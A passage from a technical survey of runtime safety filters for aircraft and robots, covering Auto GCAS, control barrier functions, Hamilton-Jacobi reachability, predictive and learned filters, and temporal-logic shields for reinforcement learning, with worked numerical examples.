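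These counts depend partly on judgement. After the 2016 rescue, the instructor could not tell whether the student had woken in time until they watched the cockpit recording. A list of saves also leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent, so it cannot confirm the 98% target.

### Other aircraft in the way

Auto GCAS does not protect against mid-air collisions, which account for 24% of the F-16s lost in operations. Its pull-up could even cause one. The Air Force therefore developed a companion system that chooses among nine manoeuvres, including pushing the nose down and holding course. Aircraft continuously exchange data and coordinate their manoeuvres through pods that they often carry in training. The system is designed to prevent training accidents and relies on both aircraft taking part.

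Combining the two systems meant that one system's correction could break the other's rule, a problem Bauer and colleagues had identified in theory. Engineers had to stop the system for avoiding other aircraft from steering an aircraft into the ground, and the system for avoiding the ground from pulling it into another aircraft's path.

Adapting Auto GCAS to other aircraft also took work. Newer F-16s needed only a software update, but older ones had analogue flight computers and needed extra processor cards. The F-22 programme kept the recovery manoeuvre but replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude. A heavily loaded transport aircraft may not be able to climb over a mountain, so researchers considered having it turn to the side instead. F-35s began receiving the system in 2019.

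### From one system to a discipline

Auto GCAS guards a human pilot, but engineers wanted the same protection for software they could not certify. In *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems*, Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues (2013) made the Air Force's case for moving much of the certification burden to a verified monitor and fallback, because nobody can test adaptive or autonomous software in every possible situation before it flies. They credit Barron Associates, a small research company, and Lockheed Martin with the original concept of "run time assurance", and note that it closely resembles Simplex.

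Clark and colleagues use the familiar switching rule that every state the plant could reach before the safe controller takes over must be recoverable, but they also count the delay between recognising that a switch is needed and completing it, including the time for computation and for messages between components. In the braking example, 0.1 s of this delay would have the same effect as Desai and colleagues' second decision period, which moved the switch from 3.55 m to 4.7 m. Clark and colleagues also switch when a monitor detects a fault in the advanced controller, even if the plant is still recoverable. To give the advanced controller more room, they suggest a third controller that steers the plant back into the recoverable set from some states outside it and then hands over to the safe controller.

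An aircraft may need several such switches because unproved software can run at several levels. One program plans the mission, another manages the flight, a third computes the guidance commands and a fourth moves the control surfaces. If the mission planner produces a route through a mountain, the aircraft may still be able to follow every lower-level command without losing stability, so a monitor that checks only stability would not detect the error.

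John Schierman's team at Barron Associates gave each level its own monitor and a contract stating what that level may assume and what it must guarantee. For example, if the control and guidance levels meet their constraints and the flight manager receives valid inputs, the aircraft must follow its path and keep a safe position. Engineers can then check each level separately before checking how they fit together. Schierman explains in *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* that the contracts need different kinds of mathematics. Limits on tracking errors suit the control level, while decisions about a mission may need temporal logic. On the team's 2014 poster, the mission-planning contract was still marked "TBD". *Runtime Assurance for Autonomous Aerospace Systems* (2020), by Clark, Richards, Schierman and colleagues, later presented a framework for unmanned aircraft.

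Regulators also took an interest in runtime assurance. Engineers from the Air Force, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) helped write *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* (Hook, Clark and colleagues, 2016), which considered the method as a way to certify autopilots for small aircraft. The standards organisation ASTM published its first standard on the subject, F3269-17, for unmanned aircraft. The stated goal of *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) is to persuade the FAA that a monitor built this way is good enough to let developers keep changing the complex software without recertifying the aircraft, which was also the purpose of Simplex.

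ASTM (2021) revised the standard as F3269-21, which it still listed as active in 2026. The revised standard sets requirements for the parts of the architecture, including the switch and the recovery function. Its first worked example is ground collision avoidance, and others cover a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts an aircraft's flight controls.

The standard is meant to support certification or permission to operate, but following it is not enough to obtain either. A NASA report by Brat and Pai offers only preliminary recommendations to help the FAA and industry develop regulations and guidance.

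### A neural network on the taxiway

Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, applied the architecture to an aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and steers accordingly. Aviation software rules require evidence that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Engineers cannot get this evidence by tracing a neural network's code, because no line of the code corresponds to a requirement.

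The monitors estimate the aircraft's position without using the network. The preferred one adds up GPS velocity measurements over time. Another finds the painted line with conventional image processing and also corrects the GPS estimate when it drifts. If neither is available, a third uses measured acceleration, starting from the last good position. A selector chooses the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then commands the aircraft to travel at normal speed, slow down or stop, depending on where it would come to rest.

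The system has a slow setting because stopping on a runway is itself a hazard. Suppose the aircraft is taxiing at 10 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s² and is heading 5° away from the centre line. It needs 25 m to stop and drifts about 2.2 m sideways while braking. At 5 m/s it needs 6.25 m and drifts about 0.5 m, so it can safely continue much closer to the edge. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, and its result helps determine when the aircraft may resume normal speed.

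To provoke mistakes, the team trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe, and did so again when a network trained on afternoon images ran at noon. Cofer presents only individual runs, so the demonstration shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would fail. The slides also raise the question of whether engineers can always find a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the network. On a taxiway they can, because GPS and a painted line provide the same information more simply.

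### What changes for a robot

Auto GCAS has two advantages that most robots lack. The ground does not move, so a map loaded before takeoff stays accurate during the flight. An undamaged fighter can also almost always escape by climbing, because there is usually nothing above it. To avoid collisions with other aircraft, the Air Force needed nine manoeuvres and a data link between the two aircraft. A robot in a kitchen or warehouse has to avoid people who carry no data link and have not agreed how they will move. Stopping may also be unsafe, for instance when a robot is halfway across a road.

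The F-16 also has an unusually good advanced controller, the pilot. More than 600 aircraft carried the system by 2016, yet it has had to save a pilot only about a dozen times since 2014. Pilots can accept an abrupt 5 g recovery because it is so rare. A robot with a learned controller may need correcting many times in a single task, and it might never finish if the fallback took over completely each time.

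## Filters that correct commands (2014 to 2026)

A filter can keep a robot safe while leaving the advanced controller in charge. When a command is dangerous, the filter replaces it with the closest safe command instead of handing over to the safe controller. If a drone flying along a wall starts drifting towards it, for example, the filter removes only the motion towards the wall, whereas switching to a safe controller that brakes would stop the drone altogether.

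### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise |u − u_req|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where u_req is the requested command, u is the command the filter sends and α is a positive constant. The condition limits how fast h may fall. Far from the boundary h is large and may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as h does. Even if the controller always pushes as hard as the condition allows, h only decays like e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

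Wieland and Allgöwer proposed control barrier functions in 2007. Many earlier conditions of this kind did not let the barrier function h fall at all, so a robot could never move closer to a wall. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) extended work from 2014 that relaxed this condition. If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as forces and torques usually do, the optimisation that chooses the command is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. Related programs had already run on a walking robot and on scale-model cars, 200 to 1,000 times a second.

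Suppose a wheeled robot is 1.5 m from a wall, must keep 0.5 m away and can set its own speed instantly. Let h = d − 0.5, where d is its distance from the wall in metres, so h starts at 1. When the robot moves towards the wall at speed u, h falls at the rate u, so the condition becomes u ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second, the filter cuts a command of 2 m/s to 1 m/s and passes a command of 0.8 m/s unchanged. At 1 m from the wall the limit is 0.5 m/s, and at 0.6 m it is 0.1 m/s. If the controller keeps commanding 2 m/s, the robot slows smoothly and is 5 cm short of the 0.5 m boundary after three seconds. If the controller also commands 1 m/s along the wall, the filter leaves that component unchanged.

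A larger α makes the filter act later and more sharply. With α = 4, it passes the 2 m/s request until the robot is 1 m from the wall. But α can be too large if the filter runs only at intervals. With α = 20 and a check every 0.1 s, a robot 10 cm short of the line may move at 2 m/s, which puts it 10 cm over the line by the next check. To avoid this, the proof by Hsu and colleagues requires α to be less than one divided by the decision period, which is 10 per second here.

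Hobbs and colleagues report that a filter of this kind prevents collisions in the Robotarium, a remote robot laboratory. Taylor and colleagues (2020) used a control barrier function to limit where a Segway could operate while it learned how its motion differed from its model, according to *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021).

### Momentum and limited brakes

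The wall example works because the robot can change speed instantly. Suppose instead that it is moving at 2 m/s and can brake at only 1 m/s². At 1.5 m from the wall, the same filter orders it to slow to 1 m/s. Slowing down takes one second, in which the robot covers 1.5 m, so it hits the wall at 1 m/s.

The filter failed because it used the wrong function. When the command is an acceleration, the rate of change of d − 0.5 depends only on the present speed, so no command can make the condition true if it is false. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this remains so even with unlimited thrust. The function has to include the speed:

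h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2b),

where v is the speed towards the wall and b the strongest braking. This is the distance left minus the distance needed to stop, so it is positive only if the robot can still stop in time. If a is the acceleration towards the wall, the filter's condition becomes

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

At h = 0, this condition requires exactly full braking, so the robot can always comply. At 1.5 m from the wall and 1 m/s, with b = 1 and α = 1, h is 0.5 and the filter makes the robot brake at 0.5 m/s² or more. For the robot that crashed, h was already −1 when the filter first acted. A filter using the new function would have slowed it much earlier.

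Even a function that includes speed can require more braking than a vehicle has. Ames and colleagues simulated a car with adaptive cruise control that had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. They first used h = D − 1.8v, where D is the gap and v is the car's own speed. The car was set to cruise at 22 m/s and came up behind one doing 10 m/s. It kept the required gap, but its acceleration and braking exceeded typical comfort limits. This is because a car that reached the minimum gap at 22 m/s would be closing at 12 m/s, and the condition would require it to brake at 12/1.8 = 6.7 m/s², about two-thirds of the acceleration of gravity.

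Adding a braking limit to the program is not enough, because in some states no command would satisfy both the limit and the condition. Ames and colleagues instead derived a new function that is positive only where the car can keep its gap with the braking allowed. One version allows the largest possible safe set if rolling resistance is ignored, and a second, simpler version is more cautious. The program had to maintain the gap but could deviate from the cruising speed when necessary.

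Such derivations are manageable for a car driving in a straight line. For robots with many joints, finding a valid h is often the hardest part of the design, and Hsu and colleagues describe it as an open research problem. Yang and colleagues use barrier certificates, which are closely related to these functions, to decide when to switch controllers.

### Hamilton-Jacobi filters

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the function instead of leaving an engineer to guess it. It treats safety as a game in which the controller tries to avoid failure while a disturbance, such as wind or an error in the model, tries to cause it. Let g(x) be the margin in state x, for instance the distance to the nearest obstacle, counted as negative inside the obstacle. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that would ever occur if both sides played perfectly. A program starts with V = g and works backward in time:

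V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) },

where d is now the disturbance and f gives the next state. The value of a state is therefore the smaller of two numbers: its margin now, and the best value the controller can secure at the next step against the worst disturbance. The program repeats this until the values stop changing. The states with V ≥ 0 are the largest possible recoverable set, and the calculation also gives the best escape command in each one.

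For the drone in the original braking example, V is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. In still air, a drone 3 m from the wall, flying towards it at 5 m/s and braking at 5 m/s², needs 2.5 m to stop, so V is 0.5 m and the state is recoverable. If wind might accelerate the drone towards the wall at 1 m/s², the net braking is 4 m/s² and the drone needs 3.125 m to stop. V falls to −0.125 m, so the same state is no longer recoverable.

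In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) tested a filter of this kind on a quadrotor drone that was learning to control its height. The safety model had two state variables, height and vertical speed, and allowed for unmodelled accelerations of up to 1.5 m/s². They computed V beforehand and stored it in a table. They then started the learning program in mid-air with all its weights at zero, so the drone immediately went into free fall. As the drone neared the floor, the filter applied full thrust and stopped it just before it hit.

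The drone never crashed, but control kept switching between the learner and the filter for some time. This slowed the learning, because data recorded under the filter's commands contained little information about the learner's own. At about 40 seconds the learner managed to make the drone climb, and by 60 seconds the drone was roughly following its target, which alternated between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m.

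The system's safety depended on the limit assumed for the disturbance. In a second flight, the system replaced the original limit with one estimated from ten seconds of flight data. The new limit was not accurate enough, so the computed safe set was too large. An additional check compared the measured disturbances with the limit and applied the safe command whenever the limit looked unreliable. This kept the drone away from the floor until more data produced a better estimate. In a third test, the researchers turned on a fan, and the check made the drone retreat from the disturbed air, which could otherwise drive it into the ground. A version of the check with a guarantee for the whole flight took too much computation, so the tests used a faster version with only a local guarantee.

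The tests used two state variables, well below the method's limit of about six. Fisac and colleagues' filter switched at the edge of the safe set, which caused the flickering. Hsu and colleagues note that if V is smooth enough, it is also a valid control barrier function, so a filter can avoid the flickering by using V to correct commands gradually.

### Predictive filters

A predictive filter searches for a backup plan while the robot moves, so it does not need to compute a large safe set. At each step it looks for a sequence of commands that the motors can carry out, that keeps the predicted motion within the safety rule, and that ends in a small set of states already known to be safe. It chooses the plan whose first command is closest to the requested one, and sends that command. If some plan begins with the requested command, the request passes unchanged. If the model is exact, a plan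 also exists at the next step, because the robot can carry out the rest of the previous one.

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision system, uses the same kind of prediction but evaluates only one manoeuvre. Searching among many plans lets the filter intervene later, but requires solving an optimisation problem many times a second.

Tearle and colleagues tested this on a 1:28-scale radio-controlled car racing on a track 80 cm wide. The filter ran 80 times a second and planned 60 steps (0.75 seconds) ahead. Each plan had to end in a state close to steady driving along the centre line, within an ellipsoid computed using matrix inequalities much like those used for Simplex. A human driver with a joystick deliberately failed to steer round corners and swerved at the wall, but the filter kept the car on the track.

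The team then trained a neural network to race by imitating an optimisation-based controller. In the first round of training, the network's commands repeatedly steered the car to cut corners, and the filter intervened repeatedly. A few rounds later, the filter hardly intervened. The published results show individual runs, so they do not give a failure rate.

The working filter also had a weaker guarantee than the theory. To make sure the program always had an answer, the researchers turned the track limits and the requirement on the plan's final state into soft constraints, which a plan may break at a penalty. The ellipsoid was valid on stretches of constant curvature, but not strictly valid at the joins between them. The researchers checked it against the full model of the car with 1,000 searches from random starting points and found no violations, which is good evidence but not proof that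 none exist. They considered this adequate in practice, which is fair for a toy car, but a full-sized car would need more evidence.

### A common structure

Hobbs and colleagues classify filters by whether they switch controllers or correct commands, and by whether they use a safe set computed in advance or test safety by simulating a recovery on board.

| | Safe set computed in advance | Recovery simulated on board |
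|---|---|---|
| Switches controllers | Simplex with an ellipsoid | Auto GCAS |
| Corrects commands | Robotarium | Backup barrier functions |

A filter that uses backup barrier functions needs only a small safe set in advance. It simulates the safe controller for a few seconds from the present state and calculates how a small change in that state would shift the simulated path. From these results, it can derive linear conditions on the present command that require the path to stay safe and end in the small set. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) gives a closed-form formula that replaces the numerical search in such filters.

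Hobbs and colleagues compared the four types by simulating each on a vehicle whose controller commanded full acceleration towards an obstacle. All four kept the vehicle within similar limits. The switching filters jumped from full acceleration to full braking, which can wear out motors and jolt passengers. The correcting filters reduced the acceleration gradually and were slightly more cautious, because the α term starts to restrict the vehicle before it reaches the boundary.

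Hsu and colleagues describe every filter as a combination of a fallback, a monitor that checks commands, and a way of intervening.

| Filter | Fallback | The monitor approves a command if | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi | best escape command | V stays at or above zero afterwards | switch to the fallback |
| Control barrier function | command that raises h fastest | dh/dt ≥ −αh | nearest approved command |
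| Predictive | rest of the last plan | a safe plan begins with it | nearest approved command |

They prove one theorem that covers all of these. The monitor may approve a command only if the plant is safe now and the fallback could keep it safe from any state the command might lead to. Whenever the fallback's own command would pass this test, the filter must send a command that passes. If the fallback's command passes at the start, the plant stays safe, by the same induction that Bak and colleagues used for switching. A filter therefore only has to preserve the option of using the fallback, and might never use it.

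Control barrier functions have a fallback that engineers need not write, but the motors must be able to carry it out. The two reviews are therefore both right, though they seem to disagree. Hobbs and colleagues say that a correcting filter with a precomputed safe set is the only one of their four types that doesn't need a backup controller to be defined, while Hsu and colleagues say that it still has a fallback. In the first cruise-control design, the fallback was to brake as hard as the formula required, which could be harder than a real car can brake.

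The theorem also covers robots that know only part of their surroundings. Hsu and colleagues consider a robot exploring an unmapped building where nothing else moves. Its fallback is to brake, and the monitor approves a command only if the robot could still stop within the space its sensors have found to be clear. The robot never hits anything, however incomplete its map, provided the sensors never mark an obstacle as free space.

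*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines controlled by AI, lists what a filter needs in practice besides a correct optimisation: up-to-date state estimates with justified error limits, corrections that the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

A correction can also be safe but bad for the task. Suppose a robot is heading straight for the middle of a pillar. The safe command nearest to "go forward" is "go forward more slowly", so the robot creeps up to the pillar and stays there, although it could have gone round. Hsu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter need not reduce performance, but only if the designers optimise the task controller with the filter in place. A controller designed without it may keep issuing the same blocked command.

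### Learned filters

A humanoid robot has far more state variables than a Hamilton-Jacobi grid can handle, so researchers increasingly train neural networks to approximate V or h. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) learns smooth Hamilton-Jacobi solutions that can serve as control barrier functions, and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) covers the two methods together. The approximation invalidates the safety proof, because if a network overestimates V in even one region, the filter may let through a command from which the robot cannot recover. Hsu and colleagues state that filters based on such networks come with no guarantees, though they have been useful in practice.

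*FAITH* (2026) learns a filter from experience, without a model of the robot's motion, and trains the task controller with the filter in place so that the controller can learn to plan around the corrections. On a humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom that had to walk while avoiding a hazard, the method achieved a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward that the controller earned without a filter. If no command passes the learned safety test, the filter selects the one with the least predicted harm. In a test where the robot was pushed, it learned to let itself fall away from the area it had to protect. A filter with "do not fall" as its only safety rule would have ruled that out. The 99.95% safety rate was measured in tests and does not limit how often the method could fail in conditions they did not include.

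Learned filters are also quick to add to existing controllers. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes one for a robot hand that has to turn objects without dropping them. The filter took about four hours to train on top of the already trained task controller, without changing it. The paper compares switching to a fallback with changing the command as little as possible. *Safety with Agency* (2025) had developed the latter method to assist racing drivers without taking control away from them. *CrossSafe* (2026) trains a single safety value function for several robot bodies, so engineers do not have to start again for each one.

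A learned filter is difficult to test when the exact safe set is too hard to calculate. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) demonstrates a filter for a full-sized experimental car, for which this is the case. The researchers judged their networks against a larger network trained for longer on more data. This comparison can show that a small network has learned nearly as much as the large one, but it would miss an error that both share.

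Some researchers settle for statistical guarantees. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) describe a filter that predicts a range for how safe the next command is and switches to a learned safe controller if the range includes unsafe values. The filter adjusts its switching rule according to how wrong its recent predictions have been. In the long run, the share of wrong ranges stays below a user-set limit. The researchers call this a soft guarantee. At ten checks a second, a 5% limit would allow an average of one wrong range every two seconds. Most of those errors might be harmless, but the limit does not prevent one just before a crash.

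A hard guarantee is still possible if the network only supplies the fallback and a separate program checks it. In a design described by Hsu and colleagues, a learned safety controller proposes how to recover, and an onboard program computes every state the robot could reach while following that proposal, under any disturbance within a stated limit. The filter passes a command only if all those states are safe and the recovery ends in a set of states known to be safe. A badly trained network therefore makes the filter intervene more often but cannot make it pass an unsafe command. The reachability calculation adds some caution, and it again requires a model of the robot and a limit on the disturbance, which *FAITH* did not need.

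## Shields computed from temporal logic (2015 to 2026)

Control-theory filters suit rules about distance and speed. Other rules concern order and timing, such as requiring a valve to stay open for at least three seconds after it opens. Engineers can write these rules compactly in temporal logic, and in 2015 computer scientists began to compute shields directly from them.

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes a shield designed for digital hardware. A chip may contain parts that are too complex to verify, or that come from a supplier who does not share the source code. The shield reads the inputs and outputs of such a part at every clock tick and replaces a wrong output within the same tick. Unlike some security monitors, it cannot halt the circuit or hold back an output.

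### Correcting outputs without a model of the controller

Their main example is a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Both must also have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A program builds the shield from these three rules alone, without a model of the controller, so the same shield works with any controller, however complicated its sensors and timing.

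After the shield corrects a mistake, it can be hard to tell whether the controller's next output is also a mistake. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller mistakenly turns the highway green as well. The rules allow the shield either to leave only the farm road green or to turn both roads red, and whether the next output is a mistake depends on which of these the controller should have produced. Bloem and colleagues' shield tracks both possibilities and counts a later output as a second mistake only if neither would allow it.

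The choice of correction also affects how long the shield must keep interfering. If it leaves the farm road green and the controller then gives green to the highway alone, the shield must interfere again, because the rules forbid that direct change. If it turns both roads red, any legal output can follow, so the shield can stop interfering after one step. Bloem and colleagues call a shield k-stabilizing if it departs from the controller's outputs for at most k steps in a row once the controller has made a violation unavoidable. Their program starts with k = 1 and raises k by one until it finds a shield.

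For the traffic light, k = 1 was enough. The researchers planted two bugs in a controller. One occasionally switched the green light directly from the farm road to the highway, and the other failed to turn the farm road's light red for an emergency vehicle. In the test run, the shield changed one output for each bug and left all the others unchanged.

The limit of k steps depends on mistakes being rare. If the controller makes another mistake before a recovery has finished, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but has no limit on how often it overrides the controller.

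For some rules, no finite k works. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a rule that forces the system to make a choice at the first step and keep to it forever. Suppose a warehouse robot must stay in either the left lane or the right lane for its whole shift, and its controller first commands a position across both. The shield has to pick a lane. If it picks the left, the controller may command the right lane from then on. Those commands are consistent with an initial choice of the right lane, so they don't count as a second mistake, but the shield has to override every one of them for the rest of the shift. The same problem can arise if the shield picks the right lane and the controller then commands the left.

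The time needed to compute a shield can grow exponentially with the size of the rules. For a circuit that shares a data bus between components, computing the shield took between 0.1 seconds and about four minutes for six of nine sets of rules, and did not finish within an hour for the other three. Bloem and colleagues expect this growth to matter little in practice, because most systems have only a few critical rules.

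### Adding a model of the surroundings

The traffic light shield also works without a model of the physical world, because a lamp changes as soon as the command arrives. A water tank or a moving car responds more slowly, so its shield needs such a model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) added one and applied shields to controllers that learn by trial and error.

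In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its policy (its method of choosing actions) to collect more reward. Its surroundings form a Markov decision process, a set of states in which each action leads to the next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent has to learn without knowing these probabilities.

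An engineer supplies the shield with a rule and an abstraction. The rule is a safety automaton, which works like Schneider's security automata but enters an error state when the rule is broken. The abstraction is a simplified model of the surroundings that lists the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. It can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule, but it must include every outcome that could really occur.

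A program combines the abstraction and the automaton into a game between the system and the environment. The system chooses actions, and the environment chooses any outcome that the abstraction allows. The system loses if the automaton ever enters its error state. The winning region contains every state from which the system can avoid losing, whatever the environment does. To find it, the program starts with all the safe states and repeatedly removes those from which the environment could force the game out of the remaining set, until there are none left to remove.

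The winning region is a recoverable set, but its states record the progress of a rule as well as the condition of the plant. The shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the game inside the region. Every state in the region has at least one such action, so nobody has to write a safe controller.

### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. The agent operates the valve and has to learn which water levels need the least energy for heating. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. In temporal logic, the rule is

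G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X closed) → XX closed ∧ XXX closed)
∧ G((closed ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open),

where G means "always", ∧ means "and", and each X moves one second ahead. The second line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds.

The safe levels, in whole litres, are 1 to 99. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds. If it opens at 94 litres, the level rises in the worst case to 96, 98 and then 100. From 93 litres, the level reaches at most 99 before the valve can close. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres.

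The program finds this limit by working backward. It first removes the state in which the tank holds 98 litres and the valve must stay open for one more second. It then removes the state with 96 litres and two seconds to go, because that could lead to the first. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve at 94 litres, which could lead to the state with 96 litres and two seconds to go.

By the same reasoning, the shield forbids closing the valve below 4 litres. If the valve closed at 3 litres, the tank could be empty three seconds later, before the valve may open again. Closing it at 4 litres would leave at least 1 litre. If the valve is already closed and the level has dropped to 1 litre, the shield forces it open, because another second without inflow could empty the tank. The level cannot fall while the valve is open, because at least as much water enters as leaves.

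The game for the tank has 602 states, which is consistent with 100 water levels for each of six valve conditions (open or closed, each for one second, two seconds, or longer), plus two special states. One special state represents every violation of the rule. The other represents every observation that contradicts the abstraction, and the guarantee holds only if no such observation occurs.

### Before or after the learner

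A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works with a controller that has finished learning, even if its designers never planned for a shield.

When a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action, the agent can record a penalty for the blocked action, which teaches it to avoid that action but does not guarantee that it will. Alternatively, the agent can credit the blocked action with the reward that the replacement earned, but then it has no reason to avoid the action, because the shield always substitutes a safe one. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield carries out the first safe one, and the agent can learn from several entries in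 a single step.

They prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, that action would risk breaking the rule whatever the agent did afterwards. They also prove that a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes still converges under a shield, because the shield and the agent's surroundings together form another such process. In general, the agent must observe the state of both for this to hold.

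### The learning experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings:

| Setting | Rule | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | no crashes, at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | no crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s |
| Car driving round a block | no crashes into walls | 2 s |
| Submarine in the video game *Seaquest* | surface before the oxygen runs out, but not too early without divers | not given |
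| Water tank | no overflow, no running dry, three seconds per valve setting | under 1 s |

The two grids count as one setting. No shielded agent broke its rule. The shielded car learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. On the larger grid, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best route. In the water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but took much less time with one. The shield made no difference to the submarine's score.

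The car example shows how little information a shield may need. The track measured 480 by 480 pixels, but the shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. In each step, the car moved 3 pixels and could turn by up to 7.5°. It could therefore turn in a circle with a radius of about 23 pixels, so 60 pixels left enough room to turn away.

These results support the claim that a shield need not slow learning, though the researchers report them as curves rather than crash counts. They are weaker evidence about safety on a real machine, because the abstraction used for the grids exactly described the simulated world, so the proof already ruled out violations there.

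### When the abstraction is wrong

Suppose the tank's valve wears out and lets in 3 litres a second. The agent opens it at 93 litres, which the shield allows. A second later the tank holds 96 litres, although the abstraction allows at most 95. The game then moves to the state for such contradictions, which Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state because the system wins there by definition. Every action counts as safe in that state, so the shield no longer blocks anything. If the valve stays open, the tank overflows two seconds later.

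If an impossible observation counted as a loss, the environment could win any game by producing one, and no shield would exist. But the definition means that the proof gives no guarantee once the abstraction has failed, as with Fulton and Platzer's learning car. An engineer could make the paradise state trigger an alarm or an emergency stop, but that response would need its own safety argument.

Alshiekh and colleagues consider a model necessary because, without one, it is impossible to tell which actions are safe before trying them. Later researchers have weakened this requirement in several ways, each of which changes what the shield can guarantee.

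### Probabilistic shields

A worst-case shield treats likely and very unlikely outcomes alike. If a robot on a wet floor always has a one-in-a-million chance of sliding into a wall, no worst-case shield exists, because no action rules out a collision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) addressed this with probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a rule is to be broken in a given Markov decision process.

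Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, explain how such a shield works. For each action, a program calculates the probability of breaking the rule within the next k steps if the agent takes that action now and the safest actions afterwards. The shield then compares this risk with that of the safest action available. It allows an action a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ lowest available risk,

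where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses.

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows any action with up to twice the lowest risk. If the options carry risks of 2%, 3% and 10%, it blocks only the 10% action. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has one available. But the limit is relative, so if the risks are 40%, 60% and 90%, the shield also allows the 60% action.

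The remaining guarantee limits the risk of each choice relative to the best alternative, looking k steps ahead, but does not limit the risk of a whole mission. Even if every action carries a risk of only 1%, a hundred independent decisions could carry a 63% chance of at least one violation. The engineer also has to supply correct probabilities, which the worst-case shield did not need.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) presents a shield that combines the agent's policy with noisy sensor readings to produce a safer policy, instead of sorting actions into safe and unsafe. This suits a robot whose sensor readings show only that an obstacle is probably ahead. It also preserves guarantees that learning will converge, which can be lost when a shield rejects actions. However, the shield may make a dangerous action less likely without ruling it out.

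### Computing the shield during the run

A shield computed in advance has to cover every combination of state and action. For a game with several moving players, this took about six hours on a laptop, even though the shield looked only ten steps ahead. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) instead computed the shield while the system was running. While a service robot travels down a corridor, it has nothing to decide until the next junction, so the shield can use that time to calculate the risk of each turning, allowing for every way other robots might move before the robot arrives. If another robot commits to a route, the shield can update the calculation.

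They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a snake through corridors and must avoid hitting the other. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but 20 steps took up to about three seconds, and nearly 30 could take minutes. With a 15-step shield, a simple learning agent never lost through a collision during training. It then won 96 of 100 games with the shield still in place, compared with 54 for an agent that trained and played without one.

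The 2022 study tested whether the shield could be removed after training. Its neural-network agents earned rewards for cutting off the other snake. Each trained agent played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. Some shields also penalized the agent for every action they blocked.

| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
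| Shield with penalties, blocking risks above 1% | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties, blocking risks above 50% | 741 | 925 |

The agents that had trained with a shield did worst without one, because they had never experienced the collisions from which the other agent learned to be careful. Penalties helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that a penalty several steps before a possible collision is harder to learn from than the collision itself. With the shield in place, all four agents won about equally often and none lost through a collision. An agent trained with a shield therefore still needs it after training.

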